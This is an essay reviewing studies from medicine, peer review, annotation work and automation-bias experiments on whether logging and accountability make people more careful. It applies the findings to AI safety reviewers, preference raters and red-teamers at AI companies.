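In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for growths. This resembles a safety reviewer's work in that most of what the doctor sees is harmless, hurrying is easy, and a patient whose growth the doctor misses has no immediate reason to complain. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

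*Digital Recording and Documentation of Endoscopic Procedures* describes a pilot in which Rex and colleagues recorded seven doctors both with and without their knowledge. This design is useful because only the doctors' awareness of being recorded differed between the two conditions. Quality scores rose for all seven once they knew, and the changes in scores and inspection time were significant for four, according to The Philippine Star's *Colonoscopy quality up during video recording* (2012).

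The newspaper also reported that it was unclear whether the doctors would find more adenomas as a result, and whether the improvement would last if they came to think nobody had time to watch the recordings. The second doubt also applies to police footage that nobody watches.

A larger study in Montreal did find that doctors detected more adenomas when they were observed. *Measuring the Observer (Hawthorne) Effect on Adenoma Detection Rates* (Taghiakbari, Coman and colleagues, 2023) compared 327 patients whose procedures a research assistant observed and video recorded with 360 whose procedures nobody observed. Doctors found adenomas in 39.4% of the observed patients and 28.3% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 50% higher under observation, with an interval from 5% to 117%.

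The doctors don't seem to have raised this figure just by removing anything that looked slightly unusual. They found polyps, the broader class of growths that includes adenomas, in 62.4% of observed patients and 53.1% of the others. Among patients with polyps, the share who had at least one adenoma was therefore about 63% with observation and 53% without. If doctors had mostly been removing more harmless growths, this share should have fallen.

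That is the best sign in any of these occupations that checking improved people's judgement rather than replacing one kind of mistake with another. But the study was not randomised, and the observed patients may have had more adenomas to find. Detection of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not rise significantly. The effect of the camera also can't be separated from that of the research assistant, who was documenting every step and was much harder to ignore than software running in the background.

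A plain log may also help if someone goes over the results. *The Impact of Colonoscopy Quality Control Table on Adenoma Detection Rates* (Deng, Zhi and colleagues, 2016) studied a Chinese hospital where doctors began to fill in a sheet for each procedure and regularly review their outcomes. The doctors took longer over each examination, and the share of patients in whom they found polyps rose from 27.6% to 32.6%. The study was only a before-and-after comparison of 2,467 cases. Still, an AI company could offer its reviewers a similar combination of a log and regular feedback, which would be much cheaper than an observer in the room.

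### Peer reviewers with a wider audience

The clearest null result comes from the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans randomly assigned papers to two groups in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers* (2010). For one group, they told the peer reviewers that their signed reviews might appear on the journal's website. For the other, the reviews went only to the papers' authors, as usual. Two editors who didn't know which group a paper was in then scored each review from 1 to 5.

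Across 471 papers, the average scores differed by 0.04 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.17. The journal had decided beforehand that a difference smaller than 0.4 wouldn't matter, so the trial ruled out a worthwhile effect in either direction. Authors' ratings of the reviews gave much the same result.

Reviewers who expected their reviews to be published did report spending longer on them, an average of 182 minutes rather than 157. A company that judged reviewers by time spent would have concluded that the prospect of publication improved their work.

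The prospect of publication may have added little. Reviewers in both groups signed their reviews, so the author already knew who they were. Only reviews of accepted papers could appear online, and the journal accepted 22% of the papers in the group whose reviews could be published. Nobody audited the reviews for missed errors or penalised anyone for a bad one. The trial is therefore good evidence that a wider audience does little to improve the work of people who already sign it. It is weaker evidence about anonymous raters whose work nobody has ever checked.

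Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that the reviewers willing to see their reviews published may also have been the ones who would write good reviews anyway. Of the 1,039 people the journal approached, 55% declined to take part.

The journal's earlier trial, from 1999, had a similar result. According to a summary by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes openness in biology publishing, asking reviewers to reveal their identity to the author had no important effect on the quality of reviews, but more of them refused to review. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a wider survey of the research, describes the effects of open peer review on quality as neutral to positive. It includes a trial at a psychiatry journal in which signed reviews were significantly better.

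*The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) examined 18,525 reviews at five journals and found that publishing the reports did not significantly reduce people's willingness to review. Still, an AI company that introduces recording should track which reviewers leave or turn down work. If the most careful reviewers dislike being recorded and have other options, the average quality of the work could fall even if nobody who stays gets worse.

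### If only missed harms come to light

Whether a shift between errors is good depends on how much harm each error does. In the tennis data, officials made 5.6 mistaken "in" calls and 8.3 mistaken "out" calls per 100 balls within 100 mm of the line before challenges were introduced, and 6.2 and 6.3 afterwards. That is an improvement if the two mistakes are equally harmful. Almog and colleagues calculate that if a mistaken "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, the change in officials' behaviour would make the system less valuable, even with fewer mistakes in total.

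A safety reviewer faces a similar choice when a flagged case is unclear. They can close it and risk missing a harm, or escalate it and risk a false alarm. Let h be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the case is harmful, m the penalty they can expect for closing a harmful case, and f the penalty they can expect for escalating a harmless one. As in the deterrence sum, both allow for the chance that the mistake never comes to light. Closing the case costs the reviewer h × m on average and escalating it costs (1 − h) × f, so they are better off escalating when

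h > f / (f + m).

If the company investigates only missed harms, f is zero and the safest course is to escalate anything with the slightest chance of being harmful.

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 flagged cases, 80 of which are harmful. On a first reading, 50 look alarming (40 of these are harmful), 100 look doubtful (25 harmful), 250 look slightly odd (10 harmful) and 600 look ordinary (5 harmful). Missing a harmful case costs the company $500, and a false alarm costs it $50 in wasted work.

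| What the reviewer escalates | Harms caught | Harms missed | False alarms | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming cases only | 40 | 40 | 10 | $20,500 |
| Alarming and doubtful cases | 65 | 15 | 85 | $11,750 |
| Everything except ordinary cases | 75 | 5 | 325 | $18,750 |
| Everything | 80 | 0 | 920 | $46,000 |

The company does best if the reviewer escalates the alarming and doubtful cases. Suppose the reviewer already does this when the company starts recording, and the company disciplines people only for missed harms. The reviewer then starts escalating the slightly odd cases too. Missed harms fall by two-thirds, so a manager who looks only at those will think recording has worked. But false alarms nearly quadruple, and the total cost rises by 60%. Whoever receives the escalations now finds a real harm in 19% of them instead of 43%, and may start to skim them.

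A more diligent reviewer who read the full transcripts of the 100 doubtful cases and sorted them correctly would still catch 65 harms, but with only 10 false alarms. The cost would fall to $8,000. The company has to count both missed harms and false alarms to tell this reviewer from one who just escalates more.

Pressure to escalate can still be useful if reviewers were already too lenient. A reviewer with automation bias, who closes everything the monitor labels "probably benign", may be escalating only the alarming cases. If the pressure moved that reviewer down one row of the table, the company would save $8,750, even if the reviewer judged each case no better than before.

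Reviewers at some companies will instead be under pressure to escalate fewer cases, because someone looks at every escalated case and finds the false alarms, while a missed harm may never be discovered. Suppose each false alarm irritates colleagues, which is as bad for the reviewer as losing $10, and a missed harm carries a $500 penalty but is discovered only 2% of the time. Then f and m are both $10, so the reviewer escalates only cases that are more likely than not to be harmful. In this example, those are the alarming cases, and the reviewer misses half of the harms.

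If the company audited enough closed cases at random to expose 20% of missed harms, m would rise to $100 and the reviewer would escalate anything with more than about a 9% chance of being harmful. The reviewer would then escalate the doubtful cases but not the slightly odd ones, as the company wants. The company could adjust the balance further by mixing seeded cases into the queue, some harmful and some that only look harmful, and giving reviewers their results on each.

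## What does logging do to the people who rate AI outputs?

Unlike a line call in tennis, a choice between two answers for helpfulness may have no right answer, so an auditor's preference for the other one doesn't prove the rater was careless. This makes it hard for a company that logs its raters to know what to look for. There is also little direct evidence on whether raters work more carefully when they know they are being logged.

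In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories written by AI models. Across six questions about each pair, two readers agreed 54% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers attributed the disagreement to taste. All seven readers agreed on a few pairs where the difference was obvious, and six readers' overall choices tended to match their choices on a particular quality, such as empathy or engagement. This is reasonable evidence that taste explains the disagreement, although a reader who picked a story at random and then chose it for every question would also look consistent.

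### Asking an expert or asking again

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a rater who treats each item carefully with probability η (eta) and otherwise guesses by coin toss. Careful raters can still differ. If 70% of people would prefer answer A, a careful rater picks A with probability 0.7. The company can't see η, so it has to estimate it from a sample of the rater's work.

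The usual method is to have an expert label the same items and count how often the two agree. Let p be the share of people who would prefer answer A, and q the chance that the expert picks it. The rater and the expert agree with probability

(1 + c × η) / 2, where c = 4 × (p − ½) × (q − ½).

If everyone prefers the same answer, c is 1, and a rater who guesses on every item agrees with the expert half as often as a careful rater. If people are evenly split, c is 0, and any rater agrees with the expert half the time, whether or not they read the answers.

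Liu and colleagues propose asking the same rater again. The company slips some earlier items back into the queue and counts how often the rater repeats the original answer. The probability of a match is

(1 + (1 − δ) × η) / 2,

where δ allows for careful raters who change their minds, which they do on a fraction δ/2 of repeated items. It makes no difference here whether other people share the rater's taste.

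For expert checks, the researchers estimated how many items even the best possible test would need on four datasets of preferences. On three of them, experts would have to inspect 100 to 500 items per rater to reduce the errors to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because one answer was usually clearly better. A company whose raters each label 1,000 items a week would have to recheck a few hundred per rater every week, and could instead pay the experts to do the rating. Real audits would need even more, because the estimates assume the test can use the true share of people who prefer each answer, which nobody knows in practice.

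Liu and colleagues plot error curves for re-asking instead of giving a single number. Re-asking beat expert checks over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on the dataset with the most close calls. The last column of the table uses the formulas to make a rough comparison. It shows how many items a company must check to distinguish a rater who is careful on every item from one who is careful on 80%, if the chance of failing the first and the chance of passing the second are to add up to about 10%. This assumes the expert is as divided as everyone else.

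| Check | Matches if careful on every item | Matches if careful on 80% | Items to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, everyone prefers the same answer | 100% | 90% | 22 |
| Expert, 90% prefer the same answer | 82% | 75.6% | about 440 |
| Expert, 60% prefer the same answer | 52% | 51.6% | about 170,000 |
| Re-asking, careful raters change 1% of answers | 99% | 89.2% | about 50 |
| Re-asking, careful raters change 15% of answers | 85% | 78% | about 330 |

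The last row matters because δ has the same value for every question in the model. People probably change their minds more often on close calls, where re-asking is supposed to have the advantage. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right that raters often construct an opinion on the spot, a conscientious rater may well construct a different one the second time.

The bigger problem is that careless raters often don't answer at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer will pass a consistency check without reading either one. A rater who pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its rating will probably do well too. Repeating questions can catch raters who guess, but a company would need something else, such as seeded cases, to catch those who follow a shortcut.

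### Paying for consistent answers

Liu and colleagues also examine how a company should base pay on such a check, comparing two contracts. A bonus contract pays a base salary, plus a fixed sum if the rater passes the check. A linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checked items the rater passes.

Linear pay and bonuses both fall short of the ideal, in which the company could observe η directly and pay for it. Even careful raters sometimes have an unlucky run of mismatches, and people who dislike risk want higher pay to accept that possibility. Checking more items reduces the role of luck. With n checked items, the company's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n under linear pay, but only to 1/√(n log n) under a bonus. Going from 100 to 400 checked items would therefore cut the shortfall to about a quarter under linear pay and to about 44% under a bonus. No other kind of contract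 can shrink the shortfall at a faster rate than 1/n.

The difference comes from the pass mark. A bonus gives raters a strong reason to take more care only when they are near the mark. Raters well above it gain almost nothing from extra care, while those just above it can lose the whole bonus through one unlucky mismatch. Under linear pay, each mismatch lowers pay slightly, and the luck averages out. Frick and colleagues found in 2023 that bonuses were the best contracts when workers choose among a few fixed levels of effort. Liu and colleagues get a different result because their raters can adjust their care by small amounts.

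This result is about how fast the shortfall shrinks, so a bonus could still work better when the company checks only a few items. It also comes from theory and simulations, not from trials with workers. In practice, paying raters for every consistent answer would give them a reason to adopt a simple rule and stick to it, which is another example of the multitask problem.

### What reading logs reveal

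A more detailed log might directly show how carefully raters work. *Tracing How Annotators Think*, the study that tracked reading through cursor movements, compared its 300 participants' reading patterns with how often they agreed. Overall agreement was modest, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Participants reread something in 54% of comparisons, and those who agreed with each other did so more often. Those who disagreed moved back and forth between the two answers more often and read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word compared with 315. The share of words uncovered did not differ detectably between the groups, at 57% for people who disagreed and 58% for people who agreed.

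Slow and complete reading would therefore have been the wrong signs for an auditor to reward. Raters may read slowly and switch repeatedly between answers because the comparison is hard. Participants skipped an average of 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly towards the end. Skipping can be sensible, since finishing an answer that is clearly worse may waste time, but a rater who stops early could miss a dangerous error in the last line, such as a wrong dose limit.

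Agreement is also an imperfect measure of care, since raters can share a bad habit. The study had no group that read normally, so it can't show whether tracking made people more careful. In a pilot survey, 20 of 68 participants commented on the tracking. Eight liked it, some because seeing only a little text at a time helped them focus, and seven disliked it because it slowed them down. Logging this detailed could therefore change how people read, even if nobody audits the results.

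### What timing logs reveal

Most companies are more likely to have the time of each label than a record of what the rater read. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) used label times to examine how three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear.

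Agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Over the same project, the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. The trend was clear for two students and weaker for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of "autopilot", or repeating the same label without much thought.

The change is suggestive but small. With the mix of labels in the finished dataset, a perfectly careful rater who saw the tweets in random order would produce runs averaging about 1.6. If a later batch were 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, the same rater's runs would average about 1.85. An auditor should therefore compare a rater's runs with those expected from the items in the queue before accusing the rater of inattention.

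Speed was an even worse indicator of agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds, but the largest drop came early, while agreement was still high. The three students took about as long on tweets where they all agreed as on tweets where they didn't.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students had labelled the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when they did so more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy and similar ideas about borderline cases. But the early batches were also the ones that the students completed close together, so they may have agreed more partly because they were fresher. The students couldn't see each other's labels, but the timestamps alone can't rule out that they discussed their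 answers, which could also produce near-perfect agreement within a minute.

The labelling tool timestamped every submission throughout this decline, so logging clearly didn't prevent it. Without an unlogged group for comparison, nobody can say whether logging slowed the decline.

In the study of short stories, one reader looked suspiciously fast, taking a median of 108 seconds per pair, while the slowest took 418. Each pair contained about 1,070 words, so this reader would have had to read almost 600 words a minute, even with no time spent on the six judgements. The researchers kept the ratings because the reader was an English major and a professional reader, had worked at a steady pace, and had little influence on the results. Leaving out this reader's ratings moved the results by 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, while leaving out some slower readers moved them by up to 4.1.

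The reader's experience plausibly explains the speed, but the other two reasons for keeping the data are weak. Someone could guess at a steady pace, and removing a guesser would barely change the overall result. Readers overall chose the stories from one group of models 55.2% of the time, so removing a person who chose at random on every pair would have moved that figure by only about 0.9 points. The researchers may well have been right to keep the data, but their check couldn't have distinguished a quick expert from a guesser.

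A normal pace doesn't prove independent judgement either. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 paid participants to mark the themes in excerpts from community discussions, and showed some of them labels suggested by an AI model. In the main set of experiments, participants who saw suggestions averaged 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for those who didn't, though part of the difference may come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Participants got about 12% of the check questions wrong, with no significant difference between the groups.

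However, participants who saw the suggestions adopted them so often that the distribution of labels changed. When the researchers used those labels to grade AI models, the models appeared more accurate. An auditor looking only at time spent and check questions would not have noticed this. Some of the suggestions may have been good, so accepting them wasn't necessarily automation bias. But a company that shows raters an AI's opinions should at least log those opinions, so that an auditor can see which raters always accept them.

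### Recorded survey takers who used chatbots anyway

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of openly recording people who do this kind of work. Xu and Malkin paid 250 people to complete surveys about drones and privacy, and told them in the consent form that the study would record what they typed, where they clicked and how they moved the mouse. Everyone was paid, including anyone suspected of using a chatbot.

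Xu and Malkin flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose logs showed suspicious copying and pasting, such as copying at least ten words from the survey and pasting in at least ten from elsewhere, or pasting something for every open-ended question. Among people who took the basic five-minute survey, they flagged 8% on Prolific, a recruitment platform popular with academic researchers, and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

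Both groups had received the same warning about recording, so the warning doesn't guarantee honest work. But the study had no unrecorded group, and chatbot use might have been even higher without recording. The penalty, F in the deterrence sum, was also zero as far as pay was concerned, so raters had no financial reason to stop. The study therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if a company checked the logs and withheld pay.

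The participants were survey takers rather than professional raters. They had no ongoing job to lose, and some may never have read the consent form. The difference between the platforms probably reflects who uses them. About 41% of Mechanical Turk participants in the basic survey had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Some of them may have been working together, or one person may have had several accounts.

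Xu and Malkin then tried to make cheating harder by disabling copy and paste for 51 people on Mechanical Turk, but data quality fell. About 29% of participants gave low-quality responses, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation, or "traffic jam" to one about data policies. Almost 14% had no keystroke data, which didn't happen in any other version of the survey. Those participants may have switched off the code recording them.

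At least 27.5% still seemed to have used a chatbot. That is much lower than 83.7%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers couldn't use their usual copy-and-paste rules here. Blocking a shortcut doesn't make people interested in the task, so those who still want to finish quickly may find a worse one. A poor answer written by a person isn't obviously better for the company than a fluent one from a chatbot.

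Politely asking people not to use AI may have worked better. When Xu and Malkin did this with 50 people on Prolific, the rules flagged none of them. But the rules had flagged only four people without the request, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A second study on Prolific had more success with restrictions. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, found that 45% of people in a pilot copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. In the main study, they blocked copying and pasting and added several tests for bots, and 4.7% tried to copy or paste. Some participants who passed every test still gave identical nonsensical answers. The researchers introduced the measures together and didn't assign them at random, so it isn't clear which of them helped or whether the two groups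 were alike to begin with.

The gap between 45% and 8% on the same platform also shows how much the result depends on the rule for counting. Rilla and colleagues counted anyone who copied or pasted, while Xu and Malkin looked for a pattern. Rilla and colleagues' rule would have counted about 31% of the participants in Xu and Malkin's unrestricted surveys, many of whom may have been looking up a word or moving their own text around. A company that dismissed raters for a single paste would lose many honest ones.

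Time spent would not have helped find the others. Suspected chatbot users took a median of 607 seconds and everyone else took 372, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A simple question about a paragraph they had just read worked better: 67% of suspected chatbot users answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the rest. A chatbot could easily have answered it, so the suspected users who got it wrong had probably clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without paying attention.

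### Spam and dismissals at annotation firms

Professional raters cheat too. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded one of the data company Scale AI's programmes for Google with "spam", according to internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.* and reported by Futurism. The programme was supposed to employ experts, but some contributors submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot-generated text.

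More recently, several contractors have lost their jobs for using AI to do their work, according to Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) says that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors audit them for such shortcuts. At least some firms therefore record the work, review it and act on what they find, whereas the survey researchers didn't do all three.

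The dismissals show that the audits catch some people, but not that the other raters have become more careful. Showing that would require comparing the rate of cheating before and after the audits began, or between audited raters and similar raters who weren't audited. Some of the dismissed raters may have been innocent, since the signs of chatbot use are ambiguous.

Audits could improve a company's data even if no rater becomes more careful. Suppose 20 of 100 raters are careless, and the company catches and replaces 10 of them. If a fifth of the replacements are careless too, the company now has 12 careless raters instead of 20. Recording would only have changed who was doing the work, but a manager might conclude that it had made people more diligent. The company would have to keep auditing and replacing people to maintain the improvement.

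The threat of dismissal deters the rest more if they value the job. 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a worker for the data company Mercor who had to install monitoring software before starting a well-paid project. The project stopped after two days, and a supervisor later announced that it was cancelled. Raters who expect work to end without warning have less future income to lose by cutting corners, so the same audit will deter them less.

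Raters also need to know what the auditors want. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training among their working conditions. A rater who doesn't understand why an audit went badly can't learn much from it, and may reasonably decide it is safest to guess what the auditor would have chosen. That would defeat the purpose of collecting preference data, which is to record the rater's own judgment.

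## Are red-teamers and safety reviewers more careful when they must answer for their decisions?

Nobody seems to have published a trial that recorded or audited red-teamers or safety reviewers and measured whether they caught more faults. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on automation bias, where people make decisions with help from a machine that is sometimes wrong. Telling people that they were responsible for the result, or would have to answer for it, helped in some of these experiments and made no difference in others. What the record contains also matters. Radiologists followed wrong advice slightly more often when they thought the AI's opinion would stay on file, and freelancers rejected good advice when an evaluator could see how much they relied on AI.

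### How strongly people follow a wrong machine

Automation bias can be very large, even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

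Lack of motivation may explain some of the automation bias in other studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found it with four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people on Mechanical Turk for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all gave experts tasks that resembled their own work.

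If people follow machines because they have no reason to check, making them answer for their decisions should help. But experts also know more about the task, so this comparison can't separate the effect of motivation from the effect of knowledge.

### Students and pilots in simulated flights

The idea that accountability reduces automation bias comes largely from an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000. Students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

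The researchers distinguished omission errors from commission errors. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the machine didn't report it. For example, a safety reviewer might deal with the action the monitor flagged and overlook a worse one further down the transcript. In a commission error, someone follows the machine even though better information contradicts it, as when a reviewer closes a case because the monitor labeled it "probably benign".

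*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how common both mistakes were in related experiments. In one, 80 students tracked a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. These students knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong, but they still missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions.

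The aid still improved their overall performance, from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89, because it was right most of the time. A monitor that flags cases at an AI company could similarly improve reviewers' average results while making them worse at catching whatever it misses.

In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs, ordered some to verify every instruction, and added the word "Verify" to the aid's messages for half the students. None of these measures significantly reduced either kind of error. Students who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

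Ordering students to verify may have had an effect that the experiment was too small to detect. Students who received the order followed 3.31 wrong instructions on average, about half an instruction fewer than students who received ordinary training. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 1.5 fewer to 0.4 more.

The failure of pairs is a reason to doubt rules that require two people to confirm a decision. However, only one member of each pair could respond to events, and the other had multiplication problems to do at the same time. Two reviewers might do better if they judged each case separately and had enough time.

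The effects of accountability are less consistent than the 2000 experiment suggests. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots of highly automated aircraft had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* is more encouraging. In it, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, except when they were accountable. This is consistent with accountable people checking more when the aid is less reliable. But if the groups were of equal size, each had only 13 students, so the result needs repeating.

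### Telling people that they are responsible

Simply telling reviewers that they are responsible for a decision doesn't seem to make them much more careful. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people selected job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some read only general information about the system, some read that it could make errors, and some read that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led people to check more, but the reminder of responsibility did not. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants.

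*Check the box!* distinguishes responsibility, a duty to complete a task, from accountability, an obligation to explain and justify a decision. Its experiment tested responsibility, so it is weak evidence against audits, in which reviewers may have to explain their decisions. The result fits well with Skitka's finding that people checked more carefully once they understood how the machine could mislead them, but not when they were just ordered to check. An AI company could act on this without new logging by regularly showing safety reviewers cases that the monitor got wrong.

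Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, ran a similar test with a recent AI model, GPT-5.2. They randomly divided 96 licensed physicians into four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw the model's advice, and could then change the diagnosis if it differed from the model's. The groups differed only in what they read about responsibility.

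| Who was responsible, according to the instructions | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control group (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions (control) | 59.2% | |
| The physician, fully | 59.6% | 0.4 points higher (8.9 lower to 9.8 higher) |
| The physician and the AI's developers, equally | 49.6% | 9.6 points lower (19.9 lower to 0.7 higher) |
| "Dynamic" responsibility, with reminders when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% | 12.5 points higher (4.3 to 20.7 higher) |

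Full responsibility had no detectable effect, although the interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit. The reminders worked much better. Physicians who received them also changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, so part of their improvement may have come from accepting good advice rather than catching bad advice. But physicians with equally shared responsibility changed their diagnoses about as often as those who received reminders and did no better than the control group, so willingness to accept advice can't be the whole explanation.

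Why the reminders worked is less clear. The other responsibility groups also saw a prompt before they settled on a diagnosis, so the wording may have mattered as much as the timing. Liu and Wu warn that people might start to ignore such reminders over time. A reminder that appears only when the reviewer and the AI disagree also can't help when both make the same mistake, which is the most dangerous situation for a safety reviewer.

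None of the physicians faced an audit, but the result suggests that a company might benefit more from asking reviewers for a reason at the moment of disagreement than from telling them in general terms that they are accountable.

### Answering for the result or for the method

An auditor can ask a reviewer whether a decision was right or how they reached it. Psychologists call these outcome accountability and process accountability. Under outcome accountability, a safety reviewer can be blamed for missing a harm however carefully they worked, but under process accountability they won't be if they opened the full transcript, looked at the right evidence and gave a sensible reason.

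Making people answer for their reasoning rather than their results doesn't always produce better judgements. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand people to answer for their reasoning, their results, both or neither. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the rest, and those who answered for their results were more accurate than those who answered for their reasoning. The gap grew over time. However, people who answered for their reasoning shared their knowledge more effectively.

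Forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, but safety reviewers often don't. Serious harms are also rare, so outcomes are a poor guide to one person's diligence. Suppose two reviewers each see five harmful cases a month, and the careful one misses 20% of them on average while the careless one misses 40%. Even if every miss came to light, the careless reviewer would catch at least as many cases as the careful one in about 36% of months. If the company added 20 harmful seeded cases a month to each reviewer's queue, that figure would fall to about 8%.

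Judging red-teamers by the number of faults they find, the obvious outcome to use, penalizes a thorough red-teamer who happens to test a robust model and encourages everyone to report many small variations on one fault. An auditor could instead judge the range and quality of the attacks, but a red-teamer can cover a wide range by working through a checklist of attack types without much thought. The company could compare red-teamers fairly by planting a known weakness in a test version of the model and recording who finds it.

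### When the AI's opinion stays on file

Companies that want to detect automation bias have good reason to store the AI's recommendation next to the reviewer's decision. However, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay et al., 2023) found that keeping such a record might make the bias worse.

Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. In three sessions, they also saw results from a supposed AI program, which the researchers had made wrong on 12 of the X-rays. The radiologists were told that the AI's results would not be saved in one of these sessions and would stay on file in the other two. In one of those two, the program also drew a box around anything suspicious. The researchers left out one radiologist who had guessed part of the study's purpose.

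Among the eight healthy patients whom the AI wrongly called abnormal, the radiologists asked for an unnecessary scan 51.4% of the time without AI, 80.5% when they thought the AI's results would be deleted, and 86.0% when they thought the results would be kept. The difference between the last two rates was statistically significant. Among the four cancer patients whom the AI wrongly called normal, the radiologists missed the cancer 26.7% of the time when they thought the results would be deleted and 33.0% when they thought the results would be kept, but that difference was not significant.

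Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to disagree with an AI if the disagreement is recorded. If the patient later turns out to have cancer, a lawyer could point to the warning the radiologist ignored. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Five radiologists read eight images each, so the difference between 80.5% and 86.0% amounts to about two readings out of 40. The radiologists also knew that they were in a study and that no patient could sue them. Real legal risk might produce a larger effect.

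The box reduced missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7%, even though the AI drew no box on the images it called normal. The researchers think the boxes may have saved the radiologists effort on other images, leaving them more attention for the images without boxes. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice could have contributed. If the researchers are right, making easy cases easier could improve diligence more than changing what is kept on file.

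### When an evaluator can see who relied on AI

Making reliance on AI visible can also have the opposite effect. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers in July 2025 through Upwork, an online labour market, for a half-hour job categorising images. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The job paid $10, and the best-rated 30% would be invited to repeat it for $20.

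A human resources specialist rated the workers. Some workers, chosen at random, knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Random assignment helps separate the effect of scrutiny from the other things that usually change with it. An earlier study that Almog cites found that judges used algorithmic advice differently when public scrutiny increased, but the scrutiny increased because they were coming up for re-election.

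Workers whose reliance was visible switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the others. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They seemed to try harder, spending about two seconds (10%) longer on their first answer. But their first answers were no more accurate, and they were no better at judging when to accept the AI's advice. As with the *BMJ*'s peer reviewers, extra time was a misleading sign of diligence, and so was overriding the AI more often.

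The workers also had little reason to hide their reliance on the AI, because they knew the specialist had been instructed to predict who would be most accurate on the same task with the same AI. Almog told some of them that the specialist had heard about their strong record on the platform, but they still avoided the AI's advice. In a companion experiment, people avoided the advice even when the evaluator's opinion couldn't affect their pay.

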